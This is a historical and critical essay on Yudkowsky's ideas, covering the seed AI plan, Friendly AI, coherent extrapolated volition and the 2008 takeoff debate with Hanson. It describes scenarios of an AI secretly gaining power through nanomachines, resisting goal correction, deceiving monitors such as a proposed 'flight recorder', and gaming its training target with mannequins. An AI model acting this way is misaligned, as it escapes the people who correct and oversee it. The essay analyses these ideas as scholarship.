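Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build, so he wanted thousands of people to contribute. He chose programming as the first market because he thought it suited machines. People have a visual cortex for seeing but nothing similar for reading code, so he compared a human programmer to "a blind painter". Businesses were spending enormous sums on software, so they had a reason to pay for better tools. Every tool that understood programs would also bring the AI closer to understanding itself.

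Yudkowsky guessed that Aicore would need four years to attract many users, which left six years for everything else. He estimated that $100,000 would be enough to start and $300,000 would fund the project for three years, with one programmer working on Flare and himself on Aicore. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would raise the money. He thought the institute might eventually need between $100 million and $1 billion, or more, to reach the singularity before nanotechnology caused damage, and that most of this money would come from wealthy people in Silicon Valley.

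### How the seed AI would grow

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky had described the growth of a seed AI in terms of its computing power, its efficiency in using that power, and the resulting intelligence. A more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, which makes it more intelligent on the same computer. Growth stalls if each gain in intelligence produces too little extra efficiency.

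Yudkowsky expected the main stall to come below human level, when the program could speed up its existing parts but not design new ones. He thought AI researcher Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had reached this limit. It had done well in areas from games to chip design but could not write the code for a new subject by itself. Yudkowsky guessed that a program that understood its own architecture would get past the stall and then pass human level quickly.

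The size of the jump would depend partly on how inefficient the first version was. If a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain to reach human level, matching the brain's efficiency would free 99 per cent of that power for further growth. If it needed only a tenth of a brain's power, it might stay at human level until faster computers arrived.

Max More of the Extropy Institute doubted that human-level AI would immediately become vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky strengthened the objection by noting that people have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds tend to get stuck at that level. He replied that people cannot rewire their own brains, so human evolution does not show where a self-rewriting program would stall. This reply weakens the evidence for More's view but does not rule out a barrier. In 1998 Yudkowsky accepted that More could be right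 and that a seed AI might remain at human level for up to ten years. In the plan, he called a merely human-level result unlikely and said that if it happened, the project would have to go public and "hope for the best".

Yudkowsky expected Elisson to take over the project once it was intelligent enough. With a small laboratory containing a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesiser, it might develop full nanotechnology in a few days. Microscopic machines would then spread in secret until there were enough "to disable nuclear weapons and shut down riots". He believed this would end death. About 150,000 people were dying each day, so if he was right, finishing in 2005 rather than 2010 would save about 270 million lives.

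A machine that secretly gains the power to disarm every government has carried out most of a takeover, and what happens next depends on its goals. Yudkowsky wanted later versions of Aicore to have a safe goal system with "almost all the precautions" that a real AI would need. But judging by the sizes in his contents list, he wrote about half as much on the two stages where he required a goal system as he did on software patents.

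He worried more that people would interfere. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI is almost ready when the institute's directors lose their nerve and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted engineers to make the design decisions and to have the right to leave with the code. If governments restricted AI research, he was prepared to move the project to Australia or China, or let volunteers contribute anonymously.

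### The race with nanotechnology

Yudkowsky feared the nanotechnology Drexler had proposed, machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He expected governments and other organisations to develop weapons from it as quickly as possible and then use them for blackmail or attack. He thought the limitations of nuclear weapons had helped prevent nuclear war, and that nanoweapons would not have those limitations. But he admitted he found it "difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos".

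Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the others came first. He gave these estimates in an appendix on "navigation," his term for the skill of choosing between possible futures.

| Technology | Estimated year |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2020 |
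| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
| Contributions from people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

These dates rule out uploading but do not favour AI over every way of enhancing people, since Yudkowsky expected enhancement to make adults more rational five years before AI arrived. His case for AI depended on how far a small group could bring each date forward. He thought AI was easy to invest in and fairly easy to accelerate. Enhanced children would take years to grow up, and in 1999 he also mentioned legal obstacles. Nanotechnology might eventually improve brains, but he expected it to produce weapons first because devices that work safely inside a body are harder to make.

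Yudkowsky did not explain where his dates came from, but wrote that he might do so someday on a separate page. He once gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but nobody has built it yet. Without nanotechnology as a deadline, enhancing people would have looked much more practical as a way to reach the singularity.

The timetable explains why Yudkowsky and Vinge shared a definition but recommended different work. A sufficiently enhanced person would have met either man's definition. In the 1999 email, Yudkowsky wrote that if uploading came before AI, he would be "a big uploading fan" and would treat AI as a toy. He chose AI because he thought it was the first desirable technology on the list that he could speed up.

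Yudkowsky also had a method for comparing plans. A navigator estimates how each action changes the probability of every future, multiplies each probability by the value of that future, and chooses the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30 per cent chance of leading to a nanotechnology war and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a singularity, while another has a 20 per cent chance of war and a 45 per cent chance of a singularity. If every other future has a value of zero, the second action is better whenever a war is more than half as bad as a singularity is good. Yudkowsky never did the arithmetic because he thought rough comparisons were enough.

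He considered whether uploads might be kinder than AIs, but argued that sabotaging AI research would make both less likely and war more likely. That is a good argument against sabotage, but he went further and wrote that people could not risk being "picky, at all" about the kind of singularity they got. This does not follow, because researchers can improve an AI's goals without sabotaging anyone.

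If nanotechnology came first anyway, he wanted survival stations in space and a seed AI designed in advance to run on the much faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. He considered the seed AI the most effective option, although it meant using enormous computing power to make up for a less intelligent design and left even less time to examine the result.

Yudkowsky was already planning to develop AI quickly before the danger of nanotechnology gave him a deadline. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) dated his first recognition of that danger to 1997 or 1998, during an argument over whether defence against nanotechnology would be easy. He then decided to develop AI as fast as possible, "just like I'd been originally planning to do, but now, with a different reason". He was writing a decade later and may have misremembered, but his 1996 call for speed supports this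 account.

### Why goals seemed unimportant

The fullest version of the moral argument for speed is also a later reconstruction. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) set out what he had believed in 1997. The argument has five steps:

1. Either some outcomes are truly better than others, or none are.
2. If none are, building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else, so this possibility should not affect the decision.
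3. If some are, people have failed to discover which ones after 2,500 years of philosophy, so the problem probably needs a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence that discovers what is right will do it.
5. People should therefore build one as soon as possible.

The second step is sound if we treat morality as a matter of expected value. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better, and let D be how much better it is to build a superintelligence than not to, if so. The expected advantage of building one is

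pD + (1 − p) × 0 = pD.

For any p above zero, this has the same sign as D. But we cannot tell from the calculation whether D is positive, because that depends on the fourth step.

When people warned that a superintelligence would kill everyone, Yudkowsky replied that either killing everyone was right, so nobody should object, or nothing was right, so nobody had grounds to object. This argument omits the possibility that a superintelligence would kill everyone even though doing so was wrong.

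He later traced the mistake to assuming, without noticing, that "should" compels any mind that understands it, and that this is what people mean by "right". Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an action to be right must feel some pull towards it. But a machine could learn exactly what people call right and use that knowledge only to predict or manipulate them. Better reasoning would help it achieve its goals without improving them.

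Yudkowsky warned that he did not trust his reconstruction and found his old writings too painful to reread, but documents from the time support its main points. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he gave a "moderate probability" to life being meaningless and wrote that this possibility cancels out of decisions about where to put effort. In 1999 he said that he served "an unspecified that-which-is-right" and promised to oppose anyone who tried to program a superintelligence with Asimov's laws or to make it exterminate humanity. If the machine was going to discover the right goals, goals that people fixed in advance could only interfere.

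By September 1998 Yudkowsky still expected superintelligences to be ethical, but he no longer assumed they would spare people. He thought they might take humanity apart for its atoms because efficiency required it. He wrote that his dedication to the singularity hardly changed as the probability of such outcomes varied from 0 to 90 per cent. This was consistent with his moral argument, because on his assumptions a superintelligence that killed everyone would have been right to do so.

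The same argument affected the race with nanotechnology. Suppose that hurrying gives a 50 per cent chance of building AI before a war, while careful work on its goals reduces this to 40 per cent. Count a good AI as one and every other outcome as zero. If a hurried AI turns out well with probability h and a careful one with probability c, care is better when

0.4c > 0.5h, or c > 1.25h.

If h is at least 80 per cent, care cannot be the better choice, because c cannot exceed 100 per cent. If h is 20 per cent, care is better if it raises the chance of a good result above 25 per cent. Yudkowsky was confident that a superintelligence would do what was right, so on his view work on goals could delay it and hardly improve the chance of a good result.

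### The institute and the private team

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, less than seven months after Yudkowsky published the plan. By the April 2001 revision, much of the plan was out of date. Yudkowsky added a note that the institute had no current plans to develop the AI as open source and might not need an AI industry. Instead, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages, with the old strategy as a fallback.

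In January, Yudkowsky had thought a private effort would probably be too slow. He attributed the change mainly to a better understanding of seed AI, and pointed to the second version of his design document. When he released it two months before the institute's founding, Yudkowsky (2000) declared in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The design was weak evidence that a small team could now succeed, because nobody had built the system and tested it. He changed his method because he had become more optimistic about the engineering, while his definition of the singularity stayed the same.

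In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice that the Foresight Institute published around early 2001, the institute said its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass people. It also listed Friendly AI, or "goal architectures for benevolence", among the subjects it was studying. Over the next two years Yudkowsky came to think that work on an AI's goals had to come first.

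## Friendly AI, 2001 to 2004: goals first

In June 2001, less than a year after its founding, the Singularity Institute published a book-length design for an AI with good goals. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them once it is advanced enough to make plans about the real world. The AI had to stay friendly however intelligent it became, so he ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI remaining stupid or believing something false.

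Yudkowsky also assumed that a single seed AI would improve itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours. This was partly engineering caution. Just as an engineer should design a bridge to carry far more traffic than expected, he thought a friendly design should be able to cope with the most powerful AI anyone could imagine. But he also believed that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome.

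### Why an AI would not start with human motives

Yudkowsky spent much of the book arguing that people wrongly expect machines to have human motives. He imagined someone punching an AI on the nose. A person would get angry and want to hit back, while a young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. People evolved an instinct to retaliate because it discouraged attackers, and an instinct that complicated does not appear in a program by accident.

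An AI might work out that retaliation is useful, but it would retaliate only when this served its other goals. It would have little reason to make retaliation a reflex. Yudkowsky estimated that a reflex would make the AI at most 1 per cent faster, and it would also make the AI retaliate when this did more harm than good. He made the same argument about selfishness. Natural selection built human goals around the self, but a designer would have to add that feature to a machine. A Friendly AI would therefore not be a resentful slave holding back its own wishes.

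This is a good argument against expecting spite, but it does not show that a machine would be harmless. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that controls traffic starts running over pedestrians to increase speeds because it has never occurred to the AI that this is bad. An AI could also protect itself without being selfish. Yudkowsky compared an AI's interest in its own parts to his interest in his computer, which he valued only because it was useful, but people sometimes fight hard to keep useful things.

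The argument is also weaker for today's language models, which learn from human writing and can pick up human motives from it. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a footnote, writing that human literature might give a fairly stupid AI the idea of punching back.

### Goals as hypotheses

Yudkowsky divided the work into three problems: getting an AI to make particular decisions correctly, getting it to learn what is friendly, and getting it to want to learn. He thought the last was the only one unique to Friendly AI, because an AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist correction. For example, if it has three goals and a programmer wants to delete one, refusing serves its current goals better, because its future self will then pursue all three instead of only two.

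His solution was to make the AI treat its goals as uncertain beliefs about something outside itself. It would aim at whatever friendliness really is, and treat its current description of friendliness as a guess. Programmers' statements would then be evidence about what friendliness is. In his example, an AI is 90 per cent sure that an action, X, is friendly. The table divides 100,000 equally likely possibilities by what the programmer says.

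| Programmer's statement | X is friendly | X is unfriendly | Resulting chance that X is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single statement from the programmers almost settles the question, even when it contradicts the AI's earlier conclusion. Their silence counts slightly in favour of X, because they are more likely to speak up about something bad.

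The AI also has a reason to keep consulting the programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, it has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it consults them and a 50 per cent chance if it does not. It should therefore avoid anything that would prevent it from getting their advice.

This reason gets weaker as the AI becomes more confident. An AI that is 99.86 per cent sure can raise its chance of being right by at most 0.14 percentage points, so even a small delay might not seem worthwhile. If its confidence is misplaced, it will ignore correction when it most needs it. The method also depends on the AI believing that the programmers know what is friendly, which it believes at first because they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular but did not think it fatal.

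Yudkowsky knew that a crude version would fail. If a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, it might decide to turn the universe into copies of them. If the programmer then tells the AI that its real goal is to have goals he is satisfied with, it might rewire his brain so that he is always satisfied. In Yudkowsky's improved version, the AI still thinks that making copies is probably right, but it remembers having been wrong before and checks first, because a ten-second delay does little harm compared with destroying the American Midwest by mistake.

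### Goals that survive rewriting

A seed AI would rewrite its own code, so a programmer's correction might not last. Yudkowsky thought a correction would last only if the AI made it part of its own understanding of what its goals should be. He wanted this understanding to survive new hardware, programming errors and large changes in the AI's intelligence and philosophy.

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to outgrow its programmers' moral mistakes. Ideally, any team that succeeded would end up with the same Friendly AI. This requires different starting points to lead to nearly the same values. He argued that people's moral views depend partly on facts and on ways of thinking that everyone shares, and that an AI could improve both. That makes some agreement likely, but he had no evidence that it would be enough.

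He proposed a "flight recorder" in case the AI turned against its makers. It would store every input so that researchers could reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment. A deceptive AI would then have to hide its intention to deceive from every existing tool and every tool that people might later invent. He thought the institute could not afford a flight recorder at first and suggested frequent back-ups as a cheaper substitute.

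### Late 2002: "I knew I had to stop"

The book did not immediately change the institute's priorities. In his 2008 essay *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, republished on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he still considered Friendly AI a contingency plan, in case his earlier belief that a superintelligence would be moral was wrong. He also wanted the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

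In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traced the larger change to an unfinished science-fiction story. He had been thinking of human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, since people plan ahead and evolution does not. The story added an imaginary physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind or evolution. Looking for what all three had in common, he arrived at the idea of an optimisation process, which steers the future toward a small set of the possible outcomes.

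In this view, a superintelligence needs a model that connects actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes. The model can be excellent no matter what the function ranks highest, so a highly intelligent machine could use its intelligence to fill the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

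In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002 and wrote, "I knew I had to stop." He concluded that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI and was not ready to write code. He had previously argued that the risk of a fundamental mistake was worth taking, but now thought that a good argument for taking a risk would not protect anyone if the risk was real.

Yudkowsky was again writing from memory and was unsure of the dates, but some evidence from the time supports him. *Rationality, intelligence, evolution* (Yudkowsky, 2002), dated 18 September 2002, already discusses "nonaccidental achievement within any physical process", which is close to the idea of optimisation.

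The institute's policy had clearly changed by May 2004. Emerson (2004) announced in the first issue of the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, that the institute would not start any project that might threaten humanity's existence until it had proved that the result would be good for everyone. The design for the AI's intelligence was supposedly nearly complete, so the unfinished theory of the AI's goals was holding the project back.

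The same bulletin kept the definition of the singularity from Yudkowsky's January 2000 plan, so the definition did not cause the change. Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what a superintelligence would want, which the definition did not cover. He still expected one machine to improve itself very quickly, but this became a reason to wait instead of hurry once he thought such a machine would probably be fatal rather than good.

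Lack of money made waiting easier. The donations listed for March and April 2004 came to about $9,000, and the institute was trying to raise another $20,000 to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary, so it could hardly have hired a programming team. But this does not explain why he worked on the theory of goals instead of writing code alone, as he had once planned.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

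In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) separated three tasks: keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, choosing a good goal, and making sure the AI's goal is the one its designers meant. He thought the third was the hardest. Designers might train an AI to make people smile, for example, and end up with one that covers the solar system in tiny smiley faces. The essay was about choosing the goal.

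Yudkowsky began with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to work out what humanity would want after four changes:

- *People knew more.* They would no longer make choices that depended on false beliefs.
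- *They thought faster.* They would find solutions that they would otherwise have missed.
- *They were more the people they wished they were.* Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. His volition does not include the murder.
- *They had grown up further together.* The AI would take account of how people influence one another.

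The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agreed. Suppose a village of ten people can keep only one of its two wells. Seven vote for the east well and three for the west, but the AI knows that the east well is poisoned. All ten want clean water, so they would all choose the west well if they knew this too. The AI would therefore keep the west well despite the vote.

Now suppose four villagers think the west well is sacred and that nobody should drink from it. If they would still think so after learning all the facts, more knowledge leaves the village divided six to four. The other changes may or may not lead the two sides to agree. Yudkowsky wanted to count how strong and clear people's wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. He gave no formula for this, so we cannot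 say what the AI should do about the well.

He named three reasons for caution. "Spread" is uncertainty about what someone would want, "muddle" is contradiction among their wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to them as they are now. All three should make the AI more reluctant to act but have less effect on its willingness to prevent harm. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

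Yudkowsky called this process an "initial dynamic" and did not intend it to govern forever. Its first job was to find out what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a better version of the same process, a constitution, or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, he decided parts of it were obsolete, including his rules for weighing wishes. He left those parts in to show that he was still working on the problem.

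### Whose wishes count and who checks the result

Yudkowsky wanted to include everyone alive, because he thought programmers had no right to more influence than anyone else. He tested this by imagining that al-Qaeda was building the AI. He would want its programmers to consult all of humanity instead of imposing their own values, so he thought he should do the same.

Consulting everyone alive leaves animals and future generations out of the first decision, though the people consulted could choose to add them. It also leaves minorities unprotected. Yudkowsky accepted that if 80 per cent of people were still selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to take away the other 20 per cent's influence. Christian Rovner, one of his correspondents, was uncomfortable with this and preferred to give each person control over their own life. Yudkowsky replied that a collective process could later choose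 individual control, but a system of separate individual wishes could never choose to become collective.

He also refused to include a list of rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. The risk of error is a reason not to make a list permanent, but it does not rule out including rights that a large majority could change later.

If people's wishes did not agree, he wanted the AI to shut down safely rather than force an answer. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what people want, but he suggested a limit of about three attempts, because with more they could keep trying until they got an answer they liked.

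Yudkowsky also suggested a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and say only yes or no, though he left open whether one would be necessary. He expected any good future to contain things that would horrify people today, just as many Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage. A judge might therefore reject moral progress, and one tolerant enough to accept it might also approve a disaster.

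### One machine and one chance

These problems were serious because Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to gain nearly absolute physical power. In 2001 he summarised the engineering requirement as "Get it right the first time". If people could not correct the machine after takeoff, anything they valued but had left out of its goals might be lost for good. He thought human psychology contained hundreds of drives, so an AI with ten commandments would ignore most of them. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

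We can see how much depends on correction with a simple calculation. Suppose a design must get 100 separate matters right, has a 99 per cent chance on each, and fails if it gets any of them wrong. Its chance of success is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

If people can find and fix nine out of ten mistakes before they do lasting damage, the chance on each matter rises to 99.9 per cent, and the chance of overall success becomes

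0.999^100 ≈ 90%.

Without correction, designers would need to be right 99.9 per cent of the time from the start to do equally well. Real mistakes are not independent or equally serious, but the calculation shows why someone who expects only one chance will demand a nearly complete design.

Yudkowsky wanted programmers to specify a process that could discover human values and correct its own errors, because he did not think they could write down all those values themselves. This process had to be complete before takeoff, and its commitment to finding the right values had to survive every later change. In a May 2003 email to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky rejected "a morality frozen in time", but wrote that a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it could perform. He admitted that his 2001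 theory fell short of this.

### Hibbard, Goertzel and Legg

Yudkowsky was replying to Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). Hibbard pointed out that the institute's guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He also objected that only a superintelligence would know people well enough to apply Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness, and that until the AI became one, its programmers would choose the values that guided it. He wanted democratic governments to regulate AI because wealthy companies and governments would own the most powerful AIs and could give them goals such as profit or military power.

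Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete but disagreed about politics. He worried more about people destroying the world by accident than about people using AI selfishly, because he thought anyone trying to build an AI for profit or power would not understand it well enough to control it. He challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule that would make a safe singularity more likely, and Hibbard later drafted one.

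Yudkowsky thought the dispute came from different expectations about AI. He said Hibbard's recommendations assumed there would be no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI, only gradual improvement across society. If AI could not improve itself rapidly, Yudkowsky wrote, he might treat its effects as ordinary politics. On 23 May, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had praised the 2001 book, similarly concluded that the most important division was between people who found a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected a soft one.

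Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about learned goals. Hibbard proposed training AIs to value human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI could meet its goal with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" and would appear to work well until it was powerful enough to make them. Hibbard answered in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that an intelligent machine could tell people from dolls. That is true but does not solve the problem, because if training has given the machine the goal of producing happy expressions, it might make the mannequins even if it can tell they are not people.

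Hibbard's criticisms of the 2004 proposal were stronger. He doubted that people's wishes would converge, and asked what would stop someone else from building a dangerous AI if Yudkowsky's AI shut itself down. Yudkowsky's answer about failing safely applied only to his own AI. Hibbard also preferred continuing interaction between AI and humanity to calculating a "final" answer in advance. This criticism was partly unfair, because Yudkowsky wanted people's later decisions to change the result. But under Yudkowsky's plan, people could influence a running system only through the process its programmers had chosen.

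In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about stopping, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that researchers who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so he thought a cautious group would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not add an AI's goals later as a separate part, so research on Friendly AI was research on AI design. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there was no point in being first with a machine that would cause a disaster.

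Nesov defends waiting in his reply, but he does not address Legg's worry that someone less careful would finish first. If Legg was right, a perfect theory could arrive too late to matter, and the institute would have needed some way to influence other developers.

### Learned and correctable goals

AI companies have mostly taken an approach closer to Hibbard's. They train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, often together with written principles, and retrain them when they behave badly. They don't have to define human values completely first. Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of an AI that learns from its programmers' answers resembles this approach more than his 2004 proposal does, although today's models lack the explicit uncertainty about their goals that he wanted. His mannequins illustrate a problem these companies still face, since a model can learn to produce whatever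 earns a high score without doing what people meant.

Some critics also came to see a complete set of values as dangerous in itself. According to *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that any general AI that maximised a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. If a machine pursues one goal as far as possible, a small mistake in that goal can lead to disaster, but people can fix the mistake if the system lets them change its goals.

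Correction takes time, however. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model that improves over months and stays under their control, but they could not do this with a machine that became superintelligent within hours and resisted them. Yudkowsky had designed for the second case.

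## The takeoff debate of 2008: how fast, and by how many machines

Yudkowsky wanted a nearly finished theory of an AI's goals because he expected a single machine to become superintelligent before anyone could correct it. Hanson challenged this in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts that MIRI later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They argued about how fast AI would improve and whether one machine or many would do the improving.

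Vinge had distinguished hard takeoffs (hours or days) from soft ones (years). "Foom" is a nickname for a hard takeoff. Writers draw the line between fast and slow in different places. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes Bostrom's later categories: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

By Hanson's account, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its risks were almost unprecedented, and that some people should work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

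### Hanson: many small insights, widely shared

Hanson asked his readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool. The company plans to build tools that help it build better tools, and to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers for this kind of mutual improvement. In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools do not seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart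 much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

If AI needs many small insights, a secretive team will struggle to keep up with everyone else. Hanson later supported this view with research on innovation, arguing in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that most innovation consists of many small advances and a few bigger ones, and that, judging by citations, no field of research advances mainly through a few large steps.

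Hanson based his forecast of speed on four earlier transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Each one raised the rate of growth with little warning. If the next transition followed the pattern, it would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month. Although he expected change this fast, he thought many people and machines would share in it. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half, which is reasonable caution given that there were only four earlier cases.

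The transitions also differed in how widely the gains spread. The first form of life left no trace of any rival, whereas farming and industry left many winners. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had become easier to copy, partly through shared standards. He listed about fifteen factors that affect how far a leader can pull ahead. A few crucial design choices help the leader, as does any advantage that makes the next win easier. Rivals stay closer if they can copy one another, if they depend on one another for supplies, or if antitrust law protects them.

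### Yudkowsky: improving the thing that improves

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had grouped these events by the wrong feature, and looked instead for changes in the process that produces good designs. Before life began, a star that burned for a long time did not make later stars burn longer, so improvements did not accumulate. The first molecule to copy itself changed this, because some of its copies contained errors and a few of those were better at copying. The result could not have been predicted from earlier trends, and all later life descends from that molecule.

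In Yudkowsky's account, the processes that produced improvements had themselves stayed almost fixed for long periods. Evolution improved animals, but those improvements rarely made evolution itself work better. Sexual reproduction was an exception. People improved their science and tools but still had the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite all of its own code would have no such fixed part. Yudkowsky expected its progress to be flat if it was too weak to improve itself much, and explosive if it was above some threshold.

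His post *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the difference with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The friend spends the $500 and thinks he has understood compound interest. If he reinvested it at the same 5 per cent, he would have

$10,000 × 1.05^50 ≈ $115,000

after fifty years, instead of $10,000 and fifty payments that he has already spent. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed for a similar reason. His tools helped his engineers, but did not give them better brains for designing the next tools.

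Yudkowsky also argued from human evolution that a fairly small change in an AI's design might produce a large change in its abilities. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he noted that humans and chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago, yet their brains differ enormously in ability. He guessed that one improvement had led to another. For example, getting better at modelling other individuals may have helped our ancestors to model themselves.

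Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but the three jumps looked similar in size. Hanson also doubted that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and their writing did little for farmers. These are good objections to Yudkowsky's account of the past, but they are weaker evidence about a machine that redesigns itself, because history contains no example of one.

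In 1998, Hanson had objected to Vinge that growth had accelerated in the past while human brains ran at the same speed. Yudkowsky concluded from the same fact that the record of past growth cannot show what happens when thinking speeds up. He said he would be "downright indignant" if engineers who thought a million times faster made slower progress than people. Both points are correct, but they don't establish how much progress would accelerate if thinking sped up.

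### The mathematics of self-improvement

When Hanson and Yudkowsky met in Oxford before the debate, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky admitted that it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. Five years later, he presented producing them as an open problem.

The simplest model is Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers k more, a single first improvement leads to a total of

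1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

for any k below 1. Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the total from 10 to 100, and at k = 1 or above the total has no limit.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used this number to describe three possible futures:

- *k below 1, a "fizzle".* Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing. Millions of machines as clever as von Neumann achieve little more than one, and life continues mostly as before.
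- *k slightly above 1, a "combustion".* AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries. Growth gradually speeds up, but no single machine contributes much of it. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- *k far above 1, an "explosion".* One AI rewrites its software and buys or steals more computers. It then works out how to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories and uses them to build molecular factories.

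DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, without an intelligence explosion. A specialised program was enough for a step that Yudkowsky had assigned to a rapidly improving general AI. This counts against the order of events in his example, but not against the idea of a threshold.

The speed of a nuclear chain reaction also depends on how long each round takes. In Chicago in December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first man-made critical reaction, with k = 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6 per cent of neutrons come out late. Without the wait for these late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k, or 1,200 times as fast.

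We can also treat improvement as continuous. Let I be an AI's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that

dI/dt = 0.1 × I^p.

The exponent p describes how much a more intelligent AI speeds up research. If intelligence doubles, progress becomes 2^p times as fast. For any p other than 1, the solution is

I = [1 + 0.1(1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p)),

and for p = 1 it is ordinary exponential growth, I = e^(0.1t). The table shows how different the results can be.

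| Exponent | I after 1 time unit | After 5 | After 9 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| p = 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| p = 2 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | Infinite |

After one time unit, the three curves differ by less than 1 per cent. Someone watching the early stages would need extremely accurate measurements to tell modest growth from an explosion.

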